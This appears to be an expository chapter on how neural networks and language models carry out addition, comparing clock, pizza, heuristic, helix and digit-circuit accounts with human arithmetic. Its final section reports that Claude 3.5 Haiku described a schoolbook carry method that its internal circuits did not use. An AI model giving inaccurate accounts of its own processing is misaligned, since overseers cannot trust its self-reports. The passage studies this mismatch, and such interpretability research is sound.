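At each frequency, a different pair of wrong answers scores almost as high as the right one, so adding the scores across frequencies separates the right answer from the wrong ones. Using several frequencies matters far more modulo 113, because with a single frequency the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

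A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*. The researchers also removed parts of the scores to see what the network relied on. Removing any one of the five frequencies clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the scores had been making the network's predictions worse.

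Before learning this algorithm, the network memorised the training sums over about 1,400 passes through the data. During the next 8,000 passes, its performance on those sums stayed the same, but it relied more and more on the five frequencies to produce the answers. It started getting new sums right only afterwards, in a sudden, delayed jump that researchers call grokking. An observer who saw only its answers to the training sums could not have told that it was changing algorithm.

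### The pizza

The clock algorithm has to multiply quantities that depend on *a* by quantities that depend on *b*. Attention heads can do this because they multiply the vectors they read by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what a network would do without that ability. They trained standard one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, along with others whose attention weights they fixed so that each head could only add its inputs together.

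The second network also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between them. The coordinates of the midpoint are

½(cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

½(sin(*wa*) + sin(*wb*)) = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

The second factor in each line gives a direction that depends only on *a* + *b*. The first factor gives the midpoint's distance from the centre and which side it is on. All pairs with the same answer therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Modulo 7, the pairs 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 5 + 4 all give 2, and their midpoints lie on the line at 51.4 degrees, with the midpoint for 5 + 4 on the opposite side of the centre from the other two. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza, and the network has to compute which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

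It can do that with absolute values, which ignore the side of the centre. Absolute values are easy for the artificial neurons in the feed-forward part, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them, one receiving *x* and the other −*x*, add up to |*x*|. The direction of the midpoint is only half the angle the network needs, but |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, so subtracting one absolute value from another roughly doubles it. The score for an answer *c* comes out at approximately

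|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. With *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 5 + 1. The numbers 5 and 1 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet. The right answer scores 0.34 higher than the next-best answer for 5 + 4, but only 0.08 higher for 5 + 1. In the clock, the difference is 0.38 for both.

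The clock and pizza algorithms both take a single forward pass, but they have different complexity profiles, which show up in how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell their networks apart. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on *a* − *b*. When they restricted this network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and none for certain values of *a* − *b*. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores under those conditions, against 75% for the clock formula. The standard network's accuracy with one circle did not depend on *a* − *b*.

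They also measured how a score changed when they nudged the vector for *a* or *b*. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so both nudges should have the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing *a* depends on *b*. The effects of the two nudges were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the standard one.

With all their circles intact, both networks always answered correctly, so the difference did not show in their answers. Extra frequencies can also hide the difference in the scores. Modulo 7, any two different numbers get the factors 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 from the frequencies 1, 2 and 3, in some order. If the network gives the three frequencies the same weight, 5 + 4 and 5 + 1 become equally hard, and only doubles such as 5 + 5 are easier. A complexity profile can distinguish the algorithms, but researchers must be able to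 read the scores and, in some cases, take the network apart first.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks, varying how much attention was fixed, from not at all to completely. As they allowed attention to vary more, networks switched from the pizza to the clock, and wider networks switched only when attention could vary more. Some networks near the boundary seemed to use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. The clock and the pizza are the best understood solutions to modular addition, but most networks in these experiments used neither. Of the one-layer networks that learned to add perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%.

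### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it down to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Mathematicians call each of these evenly spaced lists a coset.

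A prime number such as 7 or 113 doesn't divide up this way, but frequencies can narrow down the answer similarly. In the table for 5 + 4, the frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both groups. McCracken and colleagues call such groups approximate cosets. On their account, a network uses a few frequencies, computes for each one an approximate coset that contains the answer, and outputs the number that belongs to all of them. They prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of *p*, which is consistent with how few frequencies networks learn.

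McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In many of these, they could replace the neurons with idealised waves without losing any accuracy. Networks that added modulo 66, which does have exact cosets, tended to use the frequencies that produce them. They compare the clock and the pizza to two implementations of breadth-first search, which both explore a graph level by level but store the list of nodes still to visit differently.

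The comparison is fair, but the shared description leaves out the differences Zhong and colleagues used to tell the networks apart. It doesn't predict that 5 + 1 will be harder than 5 + 4, though it does explain why a handful of frequencies is enough for 113 numbers, whichever way a network combines them. Neither the shared description nor the more detailed one is wrong, and which is more useful depends on the question.

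A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), makes a stronger claim. It argues that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. Choosing a coarser or finer description of the algorithms cannot settle this claim. The researchers examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons. For a given frequency, these inputs should lie on a circle if attention had already added the angles, or fill a disc if it had only added the vectors. They filled a disc in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, just as they did in the pizza network. The researchers did find a different shape, a torus, in a network that received the two vectors side by side without adding them.

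This seems to be good evidence against attention doing the clock's multiplication. It is compatible with much of what Nanda and colleagues found, because they studied the neurons' outputs. A neuron that cuts off negative values turns a sum of two waves into something that contains their product, so the neurons could be doing the multiplication instead. But Zhong and colleagues' two networks responded very differently to nudges, which a shared disc does not explain. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the clock as the standard transformer's algorithm.

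All sides agree that these networks combine periodic waves. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same for an image-generating diffusion model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### From addition to shuffling cards

Addition modulo *p* is an example of a group, which is roughly a set whose members combine in pairs to give members of the same set, in a way that can always be undone. The shuffles of five cards form another group. Doing one shuffle and then a second has the same effect as a single shuffle, and "multiplying" the two means finding which of the 120 possible shuffles that is.

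*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposed that networks learn to multiply group elements using a general version of the clock algorithm. In the clock algorithm, each number is represented as a rotation, and doing one rotation after another adds their angles. For other groups, the network would represent each element as a matrix (a table of numbers that transforms vectors) and multiply the matrices.

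McCracken and colleagues report that Dashiell Stander and others trained networks on shuffles under identical conditions in 2024 but concluded instead that the networks use cosets. A network could use cosets to work out the combined effect of two shuffles. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to the bottom, together they move the top card to the bottom. The 24 shuffles out of 120 that do this form a coset. A few more facts of this kind leave only one possible shuffle. McCracken and colleagues then suggested that approximate cosets would explain how networks handle shuffles, modular addition and every other group, though they had run experiments only on addition.

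The disagreement over whether these networks use matrices or cosets is partly factual, since two groups of researchers studied the same kind of network and gave different accounts of what its parts compute. The proposal about approximate cosets is harder to test. It counts different networks as running the same algorithm by describing them less exactly, and a vague enough description would fit any two networks. To be informative, the proposal has to rule out some way of multiplying shuffles that a network could have learned.

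### Is there a right grain?

Computer scientists often think of an algorithm as what different programs share when they do the same thing in the same way. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no precise relation between programs captures this idea.

Their main example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes four subtractions for 48 and 18. A third version replaces the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, and 6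 divides 18, so this version reaches the answer without producing a 12.

Most mathematicians call all three versions "the Euclidean algorithm". A psychologist probably would not, because the versions have different intermediate states and different complexity profiles. To find the greatest common divisor of 1,000 and 1, the usual version takes one division, while Euclid's takes 999 subtractions.

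Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two programs count as running the same algorithm depends on what someone wants the algorithm for. Suppose one program needs the output of another as its input. It can run the other program once and store the whole output, which is faster, or run it again each time it needs another character, which takes less memory. A programmer with plenty of time and memory may treat these as the same algorithm, but one who is short of memory has to distinguish them.

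Even for one person with one purpose, A may count as the same algorithm as B, and B as the same as C, without A counting as the same as C, which a precise notion of sameness would not allow. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks. Using stacks of five instead of four hardly seems to make this a new algorithm. But a chain of such changes connects insertion sort, where all the papers are in one stack, to merge sort, where each stack is a single paper, and computer scientists regard these as different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues' partly fixed attention could provide a similar chain between the pizza and clock algorithms, although most of their networks that arranged the numbers in circles fairly clearly used one or the other.

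Pylyshyn's idea of a functional architecture offers a solution, because if an algorithm is a sequence of a system's built-in operations, the system itself determines the grain. The first two versions of Euclid's method are then different algorithms on a machine that can find a remainder in one operation, but not on a machine that can only subtract, where a programmer has to write the remainder as repeated subtraction. Blass and colleagues discuss a case like this and take it as a reason not to use very simple machines as the standard, because that would settle the question in advance. Pylyshyn could reply that for a particular mind or machine the question really is settled in advance, by what it can do in one step.

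Blass and colleagues deny that one relation could serve every purpose, but Pylyshyn needs a relation for only one purpose, explaining how a given system produces its answers, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. His standard is very strict, however. Under it, sorting in stacks of five is a different algorithm from sorting in stacks of four, and two clock networks with different frequencies run different algorithms. Zhong and colleagues' two networks could not be strongly equivalent whatever they had learned, because one has an operation that the other lacks, attention that varies with the input.

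### Do a transformer and a brain share an architecture?

Two networks made of different materials could still run the same algorithm. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, argue that an electrical device and a hydraulic one can be computationally equivalent. Their criterion is that the devices distinguish the same number of kinds of signal, have the same number of processing units, and relate inputs to outputs in the same pattern. Small differences in voltage don't matter if the surrounding system does not respond to them.

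This criterion works well for a single logic gate, which is clearly one unit. In a transformer, the unit could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole circuit, and the choice is no easier in a brain. To apply the criterion to a network and a person, we therefore first need to decide what counts as a unit in each.

If a transformer's built-in operations are the ones its engineers wrote, they include weighted averages, multiplications, additions and a few simple non-linear functions, arranged in a fixed number of layers. Nobody has a comparable list for people, but it is unlikely to be the same, because people can repeat a step as often as a problem requires and a forward pass cannot. Compared at the level of these operations, a transformer and a person probably never run the same algorithm.

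One could instead count what a network has learned as part of its architecture. Pylyshyn counted an operation as part of a person's architecture if the person's beliefs and goals could not change it. The nearest equivalent test for a language model might be that nothing in the prompt can change the operation. A learned routine that always runs in the same way would pass, and so might an adult's recall of 8 + 3. A model and a person could then share "recall the sum of two digits" as a basic step, even if they carry it out through quite different mechanisms.

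This approach can make the algorithm trivial. If a network only ever adds modulo 113, researchers could treat "add modulo 113" as one built-in operation. The network's algorithm would then have one step, and the clock and the pizza would be two ways of implementing it. Researchers who compare a network with a person at this coarser grain therefore need a reason for their choice of basic steps that does not depend on whether the two match. One reason might be that the same step appears in several different tasks.

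### Measuring equivalence without knowing the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva accept that the level of description has to be fixed first. They prove that if every level is allowed, any two networks that give the same outputs for a task count as equivalent, because "turn the input into the output" correctly describes both. Strong equivalence then becomes the same as weak equivalence.

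Sun and Toneva's definition applies once the level of description is fixed. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they use a sample. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, on the assumption that each variant still runs the original algorithm. Then they measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal states into another's.

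If two networks run different algorithms, the first should resemble its own variant more closely than it resembles the second network, but if they run the same algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time. Sun and Toneva use this to define a score called congruity, which can be computed without specifying the algorithm. Congruity is 1 when the variant is closer half the time, 0.5 when it is closer three times out of four, and 0 when it is always closer.

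Sun and Toneva tested it on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by seeing whether neighbouring numbers all differ by the same amount, or whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeated numbers, since a list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 with no repeats must contain them all. For each algorithm they produced 100 networks of various sizes, all at least 96% accurate.

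Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between that group and the other two algorithms. A score between 0 and 1 suits the problem of grain better than a yes or no, because it reflects partial similarity, such as that between two networks that both sort but check the result differently. The test was favourable, though, because Sun and Toneva had trained the 100 networks for each algorithm to reproduce its intermediate steps. Ordinary training doesn't push networks towards similar internal states in this way.

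Their next test used ordinary language models and sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, which a model should complete with the name that occurs only once. Earlier studies had found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use one circuit for this, and that Pythia models of all sizes use another. The congruity scores were consistent with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the largest Pythia model works the same way as a much smaller one, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to both.

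Sun and Toneva found exceptions they could not fully explain. Pythia-160M was unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small. The family averages may also be due to shared design and training data, which could make models' internal states similar whatever algorithm they use for names. A more demanding test would compare models from different families that use the same circuit, or models from one family that use different circuits.

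Middling scores are also hard to interpret. In a third experiment, Sun and Toneva found a congruity of 0.48 between GPT-2 predicting the next word of ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech. That is slightly higher than the average among the four sorting algorithms, even though the sorting algorithms have far more in common as procedures, so scores seem comparable only within one experiment.

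The method would be even harder to apply to a person. It requires detailed recordings of internal states and many variants of the system, which researchers make by switching off parts of a network that a task doesn't use. Researchers can record some of a person's brain activity, but they can't make many variants of the person.

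## Do language models add numbers the way people do?

The clock and the pizza are algorithms found in small networks that learned only modular addition. Language models learn ordinary addition as a by-product of predicting text, and many can answer most two-digit sums correctly in a single forward pass. People use several methods to add, and we need to know what these are before we can tell whether language models add the same way.

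### How people add

In 1972 the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman timed first graders on sums with answers no higher than nine. They compared several counting procedures, each of which predicts a different pattern of response times. For 2 + 6, a child who counts out both numbers takes eight steps, one who counts on from the first number takes six, and one who counts on from the larger number takes two. The children's times best fit counting on from the larger number, rising by about 400 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number. But they answered doubles such as 4 + 4 about equally fast whatever their size, as if they recalled the answers.

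Adults' times also rose with the smaller number, but only by about 20 milliseconds per unit, which is much faster than anyone can count silently. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults nearly always recall the answer and count only about one time in twenty. If each counting step takes 400 milliseconds, that would add an average of 20 milliseconds per unit. Many later psychologists explained the rise by recall alone, arguing that people meet large sums less often than small ones and confuse them more easily with other facts. Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot have since revived the counting explanation for the smallest sums, arguing that practice makes counting so fast that adults mistake it for recall. After fifty years of reaction-time experiments, psychologists still disagree about how adults solve sums as small as 3 + 2.

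For larger numbers, schools teach a written procedure that works from right to left. For 36 + 59, a pupil adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3 + 5 + 1 to get 9. A pupil who forgets the carry will answer 85 instead of 95. Adults take longer when a sum needs a carry, and longer still when it needs more than one. In 2000 Fürst and Hitch found that a second task that occupied people's attention interfered with carrying, which suggests that carrying is a separate step that needs working memory. Many people use other methods in their heads. They may add 30 and 50 and then 6 and 9, or add 60 to 36 and take away 1.

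People also seem able to check an answer's rough size, and whether it should be odd or even, without working it out in full. They reject 8 + 3 = 29 faster than 8 + 3 = 12, and they reject a wrong answer faster if it is odd when it should be even, or the reverse.

### What an average can hide

In 1987 Robert Siegler showed that averaging solution times can give a false picture of how children add. He gave addition problems to children from kindergarten to second grade, watched for signs of counting, and asked after each problem how they had solved it. The times averaged over all trials best fitted a model in which children always count on from the larger number, as Groen and Parkman had found. But the children had used that method on only 36% of trials. On the others they recalled the answer, counted out both numbers, broke the sum into easier ones, or guessed.

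Suppose a child counts on for 40% of problems, taking one second per count, and recalls the answer to the other 60% in two seconds. If that split is the same for every problem, the average time rises by 400 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller number. The averages form a straight line, but estimating the child's counting speed from its slope gives 2.5 times the real speed.

Siegler then separated the trials by the method that children reported. The smaller number predicted their times very well when they said they had counted on, and much less well when they said they had used another method. This supported the children's reports and showed that averaging all the trials had hidden a mixture of methods. There is therefore no single human algorithm for addition to compare a language model with, and the model may mix methods too.

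### A bag of heuristics

The first detailed accounts of addition in transformers came from studies of networks trained only to do arithmetic. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add and found that it handled the digit positions in parallel streams. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, verified the whole algorithm of a transformer trained for addition, including the rare cases. Researchers have no equally complete account of how a model trained on general text adds.

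In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four general-purpose models, mainly Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it must produce an answer such as 158 in one pass. They used activation patching on problems such as 226 − 68, replacing the model's internal values with values from other problems such as 21 + 17. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. This circuit preserved 96% of the model's support for the correct answer (a faithfulness of 0.96).

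Within those layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Many had a simple pattern of activity. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose some other neurons raise the scores of numbers that end in 8, and others raise the scores of numbers between 140 and 165. Many numbers fit each rule, but only 158 fits all three. The frequencies in modular addition narrow down the answer in a similar way.

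Nikankin and colleagues called the model's method of arithmetic a "bag of heuristics", or simple rules. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the problems that activated the neuron overlapped enough with those the rule covered. They then switched off the neurons for one type of rule at a time. On problems that the rule covered, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems the rule covered, partly because each problem also activates neurons of other types.

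On average, the problems that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than the problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong added up to slightly less support for the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a real algorithm, meaning a general procedure like the one children learn at school. But adding up the effects of many fixed rules is also an algorithm in Marr's sense. Unlike with the school method, there is no reason to expect it to work for numbers outside the ranges its rules cover.

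### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave a more orderly account by first asking how models represent numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% right, and the other two got about 80%.

In all three models, Kantamneni and Tegmark could approximate the vector for a number *a* by combining nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, going round once every time *a* increases by *T*. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so they call this combination a generalised helix.

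One proposal is that language models add by rotation, as in the clock algorithm. To compute 36 + 59, a model would add the two numbers' angles on each circle. On the circle of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the circle of 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. Their sum is 342 degrees, the position of 95. No separate carry is needed because the angle on the circle of 100 represents the whole number, not just its tens digit.

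To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers replaced the state for one number with a helix fitted to the state for another, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 with the real state and 3.09 with a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect. On three tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose approximation of the same size, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways as well.

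Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last position. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for *a* + *b*, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer.

However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the operation that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric rules of the clock algorithm, but the pizza algorithm also starts with circles for *a* and *b* and ends with something close to a circle for *a* + *b*, so their evidence for the helices is stronger than their evidence for the clock. The helix for *a* + *b* also had less influence in Llama 3.1 than in the other models, and they allow that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

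### A rough sum and a last digit

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and another that finds its last digit.

On the rough path, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

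The exact path resembles an adult's recall of 6 + 9, but an adult recalls 15, including the 1 to carry, while the feature in Claude supplies only the 5. The tens digit has to come from the rough path. The graph doesn't show a carry as a separate step because the rough sum already includes the amount that a pupil would carry.

Researchers could test this account by looking at the model's errors. If the rough estimate were more than five too low, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the answer a person gets by forgetting the carry. If the estimate were more than five too high, the nearest would be 105. Someone using the school method has no obvious way to get 105, so answers that are ten too high would help to tell the two methods apart.

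The lookup feature for 6 + 9 was active not only in sums written with a plus sign but also in astronomical tables, and in references to journals where the year of publication depends on the volume number. One reference was to volume 36 of a journal, and the year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the same job in different tasks, which was one possible reason for counting an operation as a basic step.

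### One circuit for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that handle one digit position. They picked out neurons whose activity depended on the digits in that position, such as those that responded alike to 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, which both end in 7 + 1. Then they swapped those neurons' values between problems. Llama 3 8B normally answers 347 + 231 with 578. When they gave its units neurons the values from 261 + 512 = 773, it answered 573, so only the last digit changed.

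The swap did not always work. In Llama 3 8B, it produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions when the researchers targeted the units digit, 33% when they targeted the tens and 68.5% when they targeted the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were between 15% and 33.5%. Changes to the other digits were much less common, which suggests that the circuits are specific to a digit position, though they don't completely control the digit.

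These experiments used only sums without carries, but a further experiment on Llama 3 8B introduced one. The researchers copied the values of the units neurons from the run on 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into the run on 347 + 231. A pupil whose units result changed from 8 to 12 would write the 2, carry the 1 and get 582. In the model, the probability of 572 rose most, and the probability of 582 rose much less. So the units neurons seem to supply the digit but not the carry, and Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model probably works out carries elsewhere.

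Some models write numbers one digit at a time from the left, which makes carrying harder because they have to produce the hundreds digit before the tens or units. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that models look ahead only one digit. For 348 + 256, looking ahead from the hundreds to the tens gives 4 + 5 = 9, with nothing to carry. But 8 + 6 carries a 1 into the tens, which brings them to 10 and makes the hundreds digit 6 instead of 5. A person who adds from right to left doesn't have this problem.

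### Everything at the last token

A person working out 42 + 20 − 15 in their head often gets 62 first and then subtracts 15. A transformer could similarly compute 42 + 20 at the position of the 20 and pass the result on. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 8B needs to do this.

The researchers prevented the tokens from exchanging information about the particular problem during roughly the first half of the network's 32 layers, by replacing each token's state with its average over many problems that had that token in the same place. They then let the last token read from the others for just two layers and blocked it from doing so in the remaining layers. On sums of three numbers, this restricted network correctly answered 99.5% of the problems that the full model got right. The figure was 85.4% for sums of two numbers and 71% for multiplication.

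The model therefore doesn't need to add the first two numbers before it reaches the third. It might still compute 42 + 20 as an intermediate result at the last position, since about fifteen layers remain. Anthropic's researchers found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku: when it completed (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 fed into the later multiplication. The restricted network also shows only what is sufficient, and the full model may normally do more.

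### Which accounts conflict?

The studies of open models all found that attention brings the numbers to the last position around the middle of the network, and that the feed-forward layers there do most of the arithmetic. Every study also found many neurons working in parallel, whereas the method taught in school adds one column at a time.

The bag of heuristics and the helix partly describe the same thing at different levels of detail. Both studies used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with closely related versions of Llama. A neuron that reads from the circle of 10 and is active only near one point on it will look like a rule for numbers with a particular last digit, while one that reads from the circle of 100 or the straight line will look like a rule for a range. Claude's exact path could use something like the circle of 10, and its rough path something like the circle of 100, though nobody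 has shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a helix.

Researchers still disagree about the order of events. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, many of which directly raise the scores of answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages, in which the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it. The two-stage account has good support in GPT-J, because a helix for *a* + *b* could replace much of the state at the last position. The evidence is weaker for Llama, and the two models may add differently.

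Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of their digit circuits. For example, a rule for results from 900 to 999 is also a rule for a hundreds digit of 9. They found such neurons in the expected circuits, but only in a small, informal analysis. Their suggestion fits less well with the neuron for results between 150 and 180, a range that involves both the hundreds and tens digits. The two studies also differ in the share of neurons they identified. Nikankin and colleagues needed 1.5% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B, while an average of about 60% belonged to one of Baeumel and colleagues' digit circuits. Different selection methods could explain this, since many neurons may respond to a digit without contributing much to the answer.

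### Digits, words and code

People solve simple sums more slowly when the numbers are written as words, such as "eight plus three", than when they are written as digits. They also report counting and similar procedures more often with words, so the format can affect which method they use.

Format also affects language models' accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 97% of a set of multiplications right when they appeared in Python code, 75% as ordinary arithmetic and 65% as word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, asked whether the model uses different neurons for each format. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and selected those that ranked highly in all three. Removing these shared neurons severely damaged arithmetic in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

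The researchers then took problems that the model solved when they were written as code or as word problems but not when they were written in digits, and copied the shared neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Naganna and colleagues conclude that such failures come mostly from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from a separate circuit for each format.

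Their results are good evidence that the formats share neurons in the late layers, but weaker evidence about what causes the failures. The copied values came from a run on the same numbers that produced the right answer, and many of these neurons directly raise an answer's score, so copying the values could correct the output whatever had gone wrong earlier. The neurons' roles also varied across formats. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and for the other operations about 20% to 25% did.

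In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close, much as people take longer to compare two numbers that are close together. But for close metric lengths, the real difference explained only 2% of the variation in the preferences of Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, while two crude cues, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. Close comparisons were hard largely because these cues favored different answers. The drop in accuracy alone would not have shown whether the models relied on these cues or converted both quantities to the same unit and had trouble detecting small differences.

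### Is arithmetic separate from language?

In people, arithmetic and language seem to depend on different parts of the brain. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reviews the evidence. Patients who had lost most of their grammar after brain damage could still do calculations with nested brackets, and in brain imaging studies, mathematics mostly activates areas outside the language network. The separation may not be complete, since one study found that the structure of an arithmetic expression can affect how people process a sentence with a similar structure, and vice versa.

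Kisako and colleagues looked for a similar separation in five language models. They extracted a circuit for each of ten tasks and tested how well it performed the others. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were relatively similar. The circuit for spelling out an expression in words was different, although its input was the same as in the calculation task. Calculation circuits worked poorly on language tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and vice versa. The broad pattern remained when the researchers changed how large a circuit could be.

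Kisako and colleagues also compared the circuit for finding the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5, with the circuit for finding a word in the innermost phrase of a sentence. Neither circuit could do the other's task. More surprisingly, the circuits for finding what to calculate first and for doing the calculation couldn't fully do each other's tasks either. The researchers suggest that the models may not work through an expression step by step, as people do.

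Language models and people both keep addition separate from language, but this similarity mainly concerns where the processing happens. A calculator and a spelling checker on the same computer are also separate, and that doesn't mean the calculator adds the way people do. The extraction method also has limits, since a closely related method produced unstable circuits in GPT-2.

### What a model reports about its own sums

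Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to explain how it had added 36 and 59 after it correctly answered 95. Claude replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the attribution graph for its answer in that conversation showed the rough path and the last-digit path instead.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch comes from how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but it had to find its own way of producing the answers, because its training text doesn't show how to add in a single forward pass. A pupil, by contrast, usually learns to carry out the school method and to describe it in the same lessons.

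People's reports have similar faults. Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained their behaviour with plausible general ideas instead of the real causes. In 1998 Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave second-graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, which need no calculation. Most of the children began answering too quickly to have added and subtracted, but for a while they still said they had. In 2001 Elizabeth Kirk and Mark Ashcraft found that adults' reports of how they did simple sums changed with the instructions they received.

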